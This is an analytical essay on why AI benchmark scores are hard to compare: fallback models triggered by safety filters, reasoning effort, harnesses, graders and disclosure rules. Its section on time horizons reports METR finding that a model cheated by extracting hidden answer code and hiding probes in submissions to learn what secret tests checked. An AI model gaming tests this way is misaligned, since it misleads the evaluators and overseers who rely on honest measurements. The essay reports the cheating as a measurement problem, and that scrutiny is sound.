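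The 8% fallback rate doesn't measure how much Opus 4.8 contributed to the score of 64.9, because tasks carry different weights. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index. In the current version, one set of 3,000 factual questions makes up 58% of the tasks but only 15% of the score, while the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 make up about 1% of the tasks and 10% of the score. If the June index was similarly uneven and the 8% is a share of all tasks pooled together, fallbacks concentrated in large question sets would have affected the score less than the 8% suggests.

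The effect is easier to work out on a single benchmark. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of them. Opus 4.8 scored less than 46% on the whole test at max effort. If it did about as well on the questions it took over, it contributed roughly four of Fable 5's 53 points. Fable 5 would then have scored about 49% with refusals counted as failures, and would still have led. It would have lost the lead only if Opus 4.8 had answered most of those questions correctly, which is unlikely because Opus 4.8 got more than half of the whole test wrong.

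### Why untouched tasks can mislead

Testers who want to measure Fable 5 alone can exclude attempts that involved Opus 4.8. Excluding them can bias comparisons, because filters don't interrupt tasks at random.

Suppose a benchmark has 80 ordinary tasks and 20 security tasks. Without filters, two models would each solve 70% of the ordinary tasks and 30% of the security tasks. One model has no filters and scores 62% on the full benchmark. The other has a filter that interrupts every security task, so it scores 70% when only uninterrupted tasks count. It appears to lead by eight points only because the filter removed the hard tasks from its score. If the filter had removed easy tasks, the same scoring rule would have made the model look worse.

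The remedy is to rescore every model on the same tasks. For two models with different filters, this means scoring only the tasks that neither filter interrupted. Each additional model can shrink that set further.

Using a shared list of tasks doesn't remove all the bias if filters interrupt attempts partway through. LatchBio, which tests models on biology tasks, found that on several of its benchmarks most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The model had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens by then. Forty percent of these attempts had opened a file in a format used for biological data, which suggests that the data can trigger a filter even if the prompt doesn't. A filter could therefore interrupt one attempt at a task but not another. If longer attempts trigger filters more often and also fail more often, scoring only the uninterrupted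 attempts would overstate the model's performance on the task. Excluding every task on which a filter interrupts any attempt would reduce this problem but make the benchmark smaller.

### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of Fable 5 with and without help. It tested models on a public set of 152 long professional tasks, such as routing a circuit board or parsing a company's annual report, and counted a pass only for full credit. Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks in the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% in Codex, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% in Claude Code.

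Because the team ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over partway through flagged tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 35% of tasks, many of them science tasks that the filters flagged as "cybersecurity or biology". The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those Opus 4.8 took over.

These figures don't fit together. If 22.0% is the average of the other two rates, weighted by their shares of the tasks, the diverted share is

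f = (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) = 15%.

The number of tasks behind each percentage probably explains the conflict. The article compares Fable 5's 22.8% on untouched tasks with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. If each model made one attempt per task, 101 is the only set size up to 152 that produces all three percentages, with 23, 24 and 16 passes respectively. The remaining 51 tasks are 34% of the total, close to the reported 35%, and nine passes among them would give the reported 17.6%.

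The 22.0% is then inconsistent with the other figures. The 23 and 9 passes total 32 out of 152, or 21.1%. A score of 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes, and the half pass suggests that Sun and colleagues averaged repeated runs for part of the benchmark, as they did for some configurations. The two pass rates are so close that a one-point difference in the combined score changes the calculated share of diverted tasks by almost 20 points. About a third of the tasks were therefore probably diverted, and the 15% comes from combining figures from different sets of runs. This estimate is reconstructed from rounded percentages, so a published count of diverted tasks would be better evidence.

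The filters apparently did not remove unusually hard or easy tasks, since the other two models had similar pass rates on the full set and on the tasks Fable 5 completed without interruption. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the full set and 23.8% of the uninterrupted tasks, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of both. On the uninterrupted tasks, Fable 5 passed one fewer than GPT-5.5, too small a difference to rank them, and seven more than Opus 4.8.

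The lower pass rate on diverted tasks is also weak evidence that switching models did any harm. The gap between the 51 diverted tasks and the 101 others is 5.2 points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 6.8 points. If the reconstruction is right, Opus 4.8 alone passed eight of the 51 diverted tasks, one fewer than the two models together.

### Private tests and data retention

ARC Prize, a prominent tester, objected instead to Anthropic's data retention terms and declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic required all users of the model to accept that it would keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize sends its semi-private puzzles to companies only if they agree to retain no data, because a leaked puzzle no longer tests whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without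 handing over the questions.

ARC Prize apparently objected to the terms for Fable 5 specifically, since it tested another Anthropic model six weeks later. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports verified scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at max effort. Some other testers also withheld their prompts from Fable 5. The independent evidence about Fable 5 therefore relies more on public benchmarks, where it is harder to rule out that a model saw the questions in training.

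### What testers did with later models

In June, Artificial Analysis described its configuration as max effort with "Opus 4.8 as fallback model". The label was shorter by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article in The Batch, lists Fable 5 at "max reasoning with fallback", and the Artificial Analysis page for Opus 5.5 uses "max with fallback". Readers can see from these shorter labels that a second model may have handled some requests, but not which model. The name matters because Anthropic has changed the fallback over time and now uses different ones for different subjects.

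Vals AI gave more information about Fable 5.1 than it had on its page for Fable 5. It named both fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and printed the score under each rule for the affected benchmarks. A later ranking of its index omits these details and lists Opus 5.5 at 66.97% and Fable 5.1 at 65.83% by name alone.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the current leaderboard for that benchmark, has columns for effort and harness but none for fallbacks. It lists Opus 5.5 at 43.4%, at max effort in Claude Code, and includes no Fable model. The same page shows top scores from other benchmarks. Fable 5.1 trails Opus 5.5 by less than five points on two software engineering benchmarks but by 23 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scores 40.0% and Opus 5.5 scores 63.3%. Refusals counted as failures could explain the larger gap, but so could a real weakness in scientific work. The list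 gives only names and scores, so it can't show which explanation is right.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports Fable 5.2's results on two leaderboards. GDPx is a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The main leaderboard covers all 11 fields, and on it GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The second leaves out cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, where filters sometimes intervene. It excludes these fields for every model, whether or not that model's own filters intervened, which avoids the bias of scoring only the tasks where filters did not intervene.

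The second leaderboard also gives partial credit, which the main one withholds in law and finance, so any difference between their scores reflects both the filters and the grading. Removing whole fields also discards the biology tasks that Fable 5.2 did complete. But checking only for filter interventions would have missed some refusals. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra but itself refuses tasks that the older model's filters blocked.

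In OpenAI's comparison on Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, but Fable 5.2's score excludes nine of the 122 tasks. Passing all nine would have raised its score by at most 7.4 points, and the increase would have been smaller the more of the other 113 tasks it had passed. This would have closed the gap only if Fable 5.2 had passed fewer than about a quarter of those 113.

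### What buyers need to know

Kan and colleagues think either of their leaderboards could be called correct. Filters make a model less useful for biology, but penalising it for refusing seems unfair if the aim is to measure intelligence. Buyers have good reason to prefer the deployed system's score, because they pay for results and may not care which of Anthropic's models produced them.

Fable 5 had more than one deployed score because API customers could leave the fallback off or turn it on. Its filters also changed after testing, when Anthropic withdrew the model for a time and brought it back with added safeguards. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks of professional work, tested both releases. On APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks, Fable 5 fell by 10.7 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging with data from running systems, where its score fell from 69.7%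 to 50.3%. Its score on APEX-Agents barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

Buyers also differ in how often they trigger the filters, so a blended score fits only those whose work resembles the benchmark. If a tester publishes the success rates with and without a fallback, buyers can weight them by how often their own work triggers one. For Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, the rates were 86.5% without a fallback and 69.6% with one. A company that triggers the filters in 2% of attempts could expect about 86% on similar tasks, and one that triggers them in half its attempts about 78%. The second estimate is rougher because it depends more on the 69.6% rate, which comes from only 23 runs.

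The objection that a blended score credits one model with another's work is strongest on benchmarks like GPQA, where Opus 4.8 supplied about two fifths of the answers. Neither the blended score of 93.18% nor the score of 55.56%, which would rank Fable 5 94th, measures that model's scientific knowledge.

The effect of the shared credit also depends on which model Fable 5 is compared with. Diverted tasks add little to Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, provided that Opus 4.8 does about as well after taking over as it would have done from the start. Fable 5's lead of more than seven points on Humanity's Last Exam therefore came almost entirely from questions it answered itself. In a comparison with GPT-5.5, every diverted question that Opus 4.8 gets right counts for Fable 5, so Anthropic's older model can help the newer one beat a competitor.

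Anthropic says it tuned the filters cautiously and that harmless requests sometimes trigger them. Counting refusals as failures shows how much this caution lowers the score, while a blended score shows only part of the effect. Testers can publish both scores and the number of diverted attempts without extra runs, because they already have the logs.

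## Comparing scores from different developers and over time

A developer launching a model usually publishes its scores next to its competitors'. Testing every competitor on every benchmark is expensive, so developers often copy figures from competitors' publications or public leaderboards. A single row of the table can therefore mix scores the developer measured with scores it copied.

### Rows that mix different tests

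Anthropic's June 2026 results include rows of both kinds. Artificial Analysis tested all the models on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges. Mythos 5 scored 28.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.1%, a gap of about one challenge.

GraphWalks scores are harder to compare. The test fills a model's context with a large network of linked points and asks, for example, which points are a given number of steps from a starting point. Anthropic rewrote the prompt to ask for points at exactly that distance, not up to it. It also gives full marks for a correct empty answer, which the published formula scores as zero. GPT-5.5's scores came from OpenAI's launch post, and Anthropic doesn't say whether OpenAI made the same corrections. On the version with 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 73.7, but some of that gap may come from the grading. Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is more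 reliable because Opus 4.8's score of 85.9 also used Anthropic's corrections.

Using a competitor's published score can also make its model look better than it would under the same test conditions. When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam with web search, it blocked sites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up. It took GPT-5.5's score from published results. If OpenAI was less strict, Mythos 5's 12.3-point lead over GPT-5.5 is an underestimate.

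Changing the grader can affect a score more than changing the model. A Google model originally graded DRACO, the benchmark of research reports. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6. The DRACO paper shows that switching graders can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. Anthropic therefore warns readers not to compare its 86.4% for Mythos 5 with the paper's headline scores.

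A developer that reruns a competitor's model may still get a different score than the competitor did. Epoch AI attributes such differences in its own reruns to settings like the prompt and temperature, which testers often don't report. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found that scores vary most depending on which company serves the model through its API.

### What lead over GPT-5.5 the evidence supports

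Anthropic's card gives three scores for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard from June adds a fourth, in the Terminus 2 harness. The table combines the two sources (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Terminus 2 | mini-SWE-agent | The developer's own tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2 | 81 (Harbor), 83 (Anthropic) | 83.4 (Codex CLI) |
| Fable 5 | 80.4 | 84.3 | 83.1 (Claude Code) |
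| Opus 4.8 | – | 82.7 | 78.9 (Claude Code) |

Within each column, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are close. Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points in Terminus 2 and by 1.3 or 3.3 points in mini-SWE-agent, and trails by 0.3 points when each model uses its developer's tool. Someone who mixed the columns could report anything from a 6.1-point lead for Fable 5 to a 3-point lead for GPT-5.5. With five attempts per task, sampling error alone is about five points either way, so the like-for-like gaps are too small to show that one model is better. A later copy of the leaderboard from Snorkel AI reverses the order for the developers' own tools, with Fable 5 in Claude Code at 83.8% and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI at 83.2%.

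The evidence that Mythos 5 outperforms GPT-5.5 is stronger. Its score of 88% is 4.6, 5 or 7 points higher, depending on which of the card's three GPT-5.5 scores is used. The closest comparison is with Anthropic's own run of GPT-5.5, which used the same harness on the same kind of computer cluster. If that run also had 445 attempts, the lead is 5 points with a margin of error of 4.6. However, GPT-5.5 ran at xhigh reasoning effort and Mythos 5 at high, and Mythos 5 ran without its deployment filters, while OpenAI's may have been active. Mythos 5 is probably a few points better on these tasks, but the public couldn't use it without those filters.

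Chance or differences in computing setup could easily explain the two-point difference between Harbor's and Anthropic's runs of GPT-5.5. Anthropic's cluster let tasks use up to three times the standard memory before stopping them.

Anthropic switched from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent for this release to reduce timeouts. That is a good reason, but the new Terminal-Bench scores are not directly comparable with those from earlier Claude releases.

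Copied numbers can also end up beside the wrong model. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) charts Terminal-Bench scores reported by OpenAI next to those reported by Anthropic. For Opus 4.8, it gives 78.9% from OpenAI, which matches the leaderboard's Claude Code entry, and 82.7% from Anthropic. It also lists OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as 88.0%, 84.3% and 83.4%. Anthropic's card gives the same three scores to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, respectively. Somebody probably shifted the numbers by one model, though it could be a coincidence, so the 88.0% is weak evidence about GPT-5.5.

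### Effects that don't add up

A reader might hope to correct for different conditions by adding or subtracting the effect of each one. This works only if the conditions don't influence each other. Suppose that model X, the invented model from the first section, scores 65% at medium effort with filters off. The other three scores in this table are the ones given there:

| | Filters on | Filters off |
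|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 62% | 65% |
| Max effort | 71% | 78% |

Starting from medium effort with filters on, raising the effort adds 9 points and switching off the filters adds 3. Together they should add 12, but the score actually rises by 16. The missing 4 points are the interaction, which is the difference between the filters' effect at max and at medium:

(78 − 71) − (65 − 62) = 4.

Effort accounts for 9 of the 16 points if the tester raises it first and 13 if the tester switches off the filters first, and neither figure is more correct.

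Longer attempts alone could produce these numbers. Suppose a filter has a 0.3% chance of stopping the model at each turn, and a stopped attempt counts as a failure. If attempts take 16 turns at medium effort, 95.3% of them finish without interruption, and a score of 65% falls to 62%. If they take 31 turns at max effort, only 91.1% finish, and a score of 78% falls to 71%.

Effort and attempt count interact through the budget. Say $8 pays for one attempt at max effort or four at medium. Four attempts with success rate p beat one attempt with success rate P when

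1 − (1 − p)⁴ > P,

provided that a reliable check can pick out a success. If max effort succeeds 60% of the time, medium effort needs a success rate above 20.5%. On a task where it succeeds 35% of the time, four attempts give an 82% chance. On a harder task, with rates of 40% at max and 5% at medium, four attempts give only 19%. Under a fixed budget, higher effort therefore lowers the chance of success on the first task and raises it on the second.

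Time limits can force testers to give models different effort levels. In April 2026, *🤖 bench* (ibetitsmike, 2026), a change to a software project's nightly Terminal-Bench runs, set Opus 4.7 to xhigh and GPT-5.5 to high because GPT-5.5 was timing out at xhigh. Some agent tools also impose or adjust the effort level in ways a tester can't correct or even see, which is partly why Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and tool.

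### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how strong an interaction can be. It consists of turn-based games whose rules the player must discover, and it scores how efficiently a model completes them compared with people. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation reports results from September 2026 for every effort level in two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
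|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to max adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness and 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 80.5 points at low effort and 35.9 at max. Part of this interaction is a ceiling effect, since a model at 98% has little left to gain. Unusually, the max run was cheaper than the low one in both harnesses, possibly because Astra needed fewer steps when it understood the games.

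The harnesses differ in what information they retain for the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of dropping old material, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

OpenAI had argued for this kind of test in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI considers this result more representative of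 real use because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and sells them that way.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same simple interface, with all the information needed to solve the games. It believes that a future general intelligence should cope under those conditions. The two positions are compatible because the scores have different uses. A customer who uses OpenAI's API with these features on needs the Provider Adapter score, while the Standard score is better for comparing models from several companies. ARC Prize now reports both, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels the harness and connects the points for the same model at different effort levels.

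The two series still got mixed at launch. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives 99.9% in its opening text. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own coverage did so. The apparent gain of 92.1 points splits into two parts:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2.

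Astra's gain of 54.9 points within a single harness is large. The other 37.2 points come almost entirely from the difference between harnesses, with a small contribution from picking the best effort level for each harness.

### Cybersecurity rankings that change with the test settings

Less visible settings can also reorder models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models, four of them specialised for cybersecurity, on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. By "pipeline" they mean everything between the questions and the final score: the dataset, the prompt, how answers are generated, extracted and marked, and how scores are averaged. Where they could, they changed one setting and held the rest fixed. They could isolate the effect of marking rules exactly by rescoring stored answers, but changing a prompt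 required new answers.

They found 15 kinds of fault. One benchmark stopped Qwen3.6 at the first line break, before it had finished reasoning, so it returned nothing. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before marking, raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but Microsoft's service required at least 16 for GPT-5.4. Every request failed, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% only because letters in the error messages happened to match correct answers. With 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. On a third benchmark, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were right, and the scoring rule ignored unreadable answers, so it scored 100%. It would have scored 0.2% if all the questions had counted.

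Berriche and colleagues then built a harness that uses consistent settings wherever a benchmark's purpose allows. Nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. They measured the agreement between old and new rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for reversed orders. It ranged from 0.73 to −0.47. The lowest value came from the computer security questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where all four specialised models dropped by three to seven places and Gemma-4 rose by six. A company using the original ranking to choose a security model might have paid for specialisation that only appeared to improve scores on the test.

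The most dramatic results are failures that a tester would notice by reading a few outputs. Typical effects are smaller. When the rule for extracting answers changed, the median change among affected models was 1.3 points. The consistent harness uses a language model to judge answers, so it isn't a neutral standard, and its makers describe it as a diagnostic tool. But sampling error doesn't explain the reordering. Across 5,000 resamplings of the questions, every shift in rank of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

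Some evidence from other fields suggests that test conditions affect scores. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, which reproduced four benchmarks, found that changing the prompt moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points, raising it on some kinds of task and lowering it on others. Removing o4-mini's tools lowered its score on a materials science benchmark from 74% to 38%. These benchmarks mostly ask for short answers, so the numbers don't carry over to agents.

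### Progress that comes from the settings

Mixing effort levels also distorts charts of progress over time. Suppose a developer published an old model's score at high effort and publishes the new model's at max. If the new model is 5 points better at equal effort and going from high to max adds another 6, the chart shows a gain of 11 points. If several releases in a row each combine a 5-point improvement with a 6-point gain from higher effort, and the effort level then stops rising, the gain per release falls from 11 points to 5. Readers would see a slowdown even though the models were improving as fast as before. The developer could prevent this by also publishing the new model's score at high effort.

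Changes to the benchmark have a similar effect. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Most of the model and harness pairs tested on both versions did better on the new one, and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1% without any change to the model. The gain differed between pairs, so subtracting a constant wouldn't make old and new scores comparable. The change to version 3.0 is less likely to mislead readers because it is hard to miss. According to Terminal-Bench, the 74 tasks in version 3.0 are much harder, and the best models solve about 34% of them.

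### Effort levels in Epoch AI's index and on Arena

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it uses the model's highest score across effort levels and API providers, to capture the upper end of the model's ability. The best scores may come from different effort levels on different benchmarks, so the index value may not correspond to any single configuration a customer could select. Picking the best of several noisy results may also bias the index somewhat upward.

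Epoch AI's data includes the effort level in each version's identifier, such as "gpt-5.5_low" and "gpt-5.5_xhigh". Both of these rows show an index value of 158.63 because the value applies to the model, not to a particular effort level. The "gpt-5.5_low" row therefore does not mean that GPT-5.5 reaches 158.63 at low effort.

The highest reasoning effort levels in the data have risen over time. GPT-5 appears at medium and high, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also appear at xhigh. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 ran with up to 32,000 reasoning tokens, and Opus 4.6 with up to 120,000 or at the max setting. Epoch AI finds that the best index value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This is a fair measure of how much the best available systems have improved with the computation they use, but it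 doesn't show how much they would have improved with a fixed amount of computation per task.

Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models, takes the opposite approach and ranks effort levels as separate entries. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, published its rankings for the last full week of November. In the ranking for agents, which uses a percentage measure of net improvement, the top entries included:

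| Entry | Rank | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 2 | 19.12% ± 2.07 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 4 | 16.13% ± 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 8 | 13.86% ± 1.07 |

Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Carbon at Max and loses to it at High, and both gaps are larger than their margins of error. The labels show the levels, but readers have to check them because neighbouring entries often have different levels. In the general ranking, Fable 5 scores 1504 at High and Fable 5.2 scores 1502 at Max. That gap is well within the noise, and because the levels differ, it doesn't show whether the model improved between versions. In the agent ranking, Fable 5.1 scores 13.15% and Fable 5.2 scores 27.44%, both at Max, so these two versions can be compared directly.

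The effort level of a model's entry can also change during a series. When Gemini 4 Neon at xHigh joined the ranking for web interface design, it tied with the existing High entry, which then left the list. Anyone tracking "Gemini 4 Neon" from week to week would have switched from High to xHigh without noticing. Because the two entries tied, the switch did not distort the comparison.

### Three time horizons for one model

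METR (2026), which tests how well AI agents work on their own, had trouble placing GPT-5.6 Sol on its long-running trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also hid code in intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked.

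METR had the same three choices as the testers who had to score Fable 5's interrupted attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which most affect a long horizon estimate, so it is not a neutral compromise. Counting cheating as failure is consistent with METR's method for earlier models, but it may underestimate Sol, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks that how prompts and instructions are worded affects how often models cheat, so a different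 harness might have produced different values.

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It used further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. That is a sensible way to judge the risk from one model, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend continued.

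## What reporting rules ask for and what developers disclose

METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon three times, treating cheating differently each time, so readers could see how much the result depended on that choice. Government institutes, researchers and leaderboard operators have written rules to make such disclosure routine. Most of the rules are voluntary, and they cover reasoning effort and attempt counts better than filters that redirect requests to another model.

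### Guidance from governments and researchers

NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, addresses all three conditions by name. It says testers should report the reasoning effort setting alongside the results, the number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them. They should also document whether safeguards were on or off and, if they tried to get around them, which methods they used and what happened. NAAIMES wants testers to keep full logs and record the model version, the test code's version and the company that served the model. The company matters because two providers can run the same model with different context limits or numerical precision.

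This is advice for outside testers, so it doesn't bind the developers who write launch posts and system cards. Tests of agents and of safeguards are formally outside its scope, although NAAIMES expects many of its practices to apply to agents too. It has no rule for fallbacks. Vals AI has two scores for Fable 5.1 on SRE-Bench, one with the fallback's help and one without, and a tester could write "safeguards on" next to either and comply.

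NAAIMES is stricter about how testers choose their settings. It recommends tuning prompts and effort on 70–80% of a benchmark's tasks and using the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This keeps testers from inflating the final score by picking the best of several effort levels, but it makes scores on small benchmarks noisier. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it would leave 18 to 27 tasks for the final score, with a standard error of up to 10 to 12 points if each task is attempted once. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

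In January 2026, NIST released *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft for voluntary use that was open to comments until March 31. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft links cost control to reasoning effort, since higher effort can inflate performance, and asks for confidence intervals or standard errors. The draft also lists the number of trials per task as a setting, mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

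The Princeton researchers think this is too weak. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they want reports to show how much the results on each task vary between runs. They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models and describe their findings as preliminary. A single run can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks, which a company can work around, from one that fails different tasks each time. This is a good reason to require repeats for agents that will work unattended, but a weaker one for a test with thousands of short questions, where one run already gives a precise average.

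The most detailed proposal for developers' own reports is STREAM, a checklist for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under its rule on safeguards, a report has to state which versions of the model the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether the full set of safeguards or a reduced set was active. A developer that tested only an earlier version gets full credit only if it estimates how that version's abilities differ from the released model's. STREAM's sample text, about an invented model, gives a date and time for each version.

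McCaslin and colleagues ideally want tests both with and without safeguards. They note that the version with safeguards sometimes scores higher, possibly because training a model to be more willing to help also damages its performance. Under the checklist, developers should also report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. Reasoning effort isn't mentioned by name, but it falls under a broader question about whether the report describes its elicitation techniques, the methods used to draw out what a model can do, in sufficient detail. STREAM is voluntary and covers only the reporting, so a poor test could still earn full marks if the developer described it well.

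The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is less specific on this point. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could hardly show that a result is reproducible without recording the effort level and the state of the filters, though this is an inference from the general requirement.

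### Rules that testers set for themselves

Leaderboard operators have more power than people who write guidance, because they decide which results appear. ARC Prize, for example, requires an efficiency measure and kept o3's incomplete high-effort result off its leaderboard. ARC Prize and Epoch AI label results by effort level.

Artificial Analysis publishes its attempt counts for each benchmark. In version 5.0 of its index, it makes one attempt at each of the 3,000 factual questions, three at each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task and five at each of 40 difficult physics problems. It scores the Terminal-Bench tasks and physics problems by pass@1. Its "max with fallback" label gives less information about safeguards because it doesn't name the fallback model.

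Rules on computation are harder to compare because testers limit different things. *gwBenchmarks* (2026), which tests agents on gravitational-wave astronomy, lists four examples. METR combines a time limit with a high ceiling on tokens, SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of turns, Humanity's Last Exam limits the length of the answer, and Epoch AI gives each FrontierMath run a total token budget. A time limit puts slow models at a disadvantage, while a turn limit does the same to models that work in many small steps.

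The astronomy benchmark instead requires agents to complete a checklist, which includes trying at least 20 approaches to each problem, and lets them use as much computation as they need. The agent stopped at exactly 20 approaches in 32 of 87 combinations of agent and problem, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried between 42 and 49 on six problems. Trying more didn't generally help, since the median correlation between an approach's place in the sequence and its error was zero. Requiring every agent to complete the same work therefore doesn't equalise effort, so reports under such a rule should still give the tokens or time used.

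Some newer benchmarks set rules for fallbacks and missing results before anyone runs a model. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), on reproducing scientific papers, has a written policy for both and scores all ten of its configurations on the same 93 tasks. Keeping all 93 in the denominator avoids the bias that arises when a tester drops interrupted tasks. Time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, depending on the task.

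*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, gives each agent one attempt per task at low effort, with 16,384 tokens, 30 turns and 20 minutes. It counts failures caused by the model against it, but not failures of the test infrastructure. The listed agent settings don't include whether any safety filters were on. Filters would rarely interrupt ordinary office work, but with a one-word entry readers wouldn't have to guess.

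### What developers' reports contain

The best available audit of disclosure is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). It compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers assessed most of the tests independently, and all three then settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

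Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied somewhere in the three reports, eight of them fully. No report satisfied the other seven, including a full description of elicitation, which would cover effort levels and sampling methods. For any single test, each report met far fewer criteria than the combined total. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

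One of their examples shows how a test condition can hide progress. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1 on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. Even so, a reader could easily have concluded from the equal scores that o3 knew no more virology than o1.

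Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so the wider industry probably did worse. The gaps don't show that anyone ignored STREAM, because all three reports came out before it. All three auditors helped write STREAM, so they were measuring companies against their own idea of good reporting.

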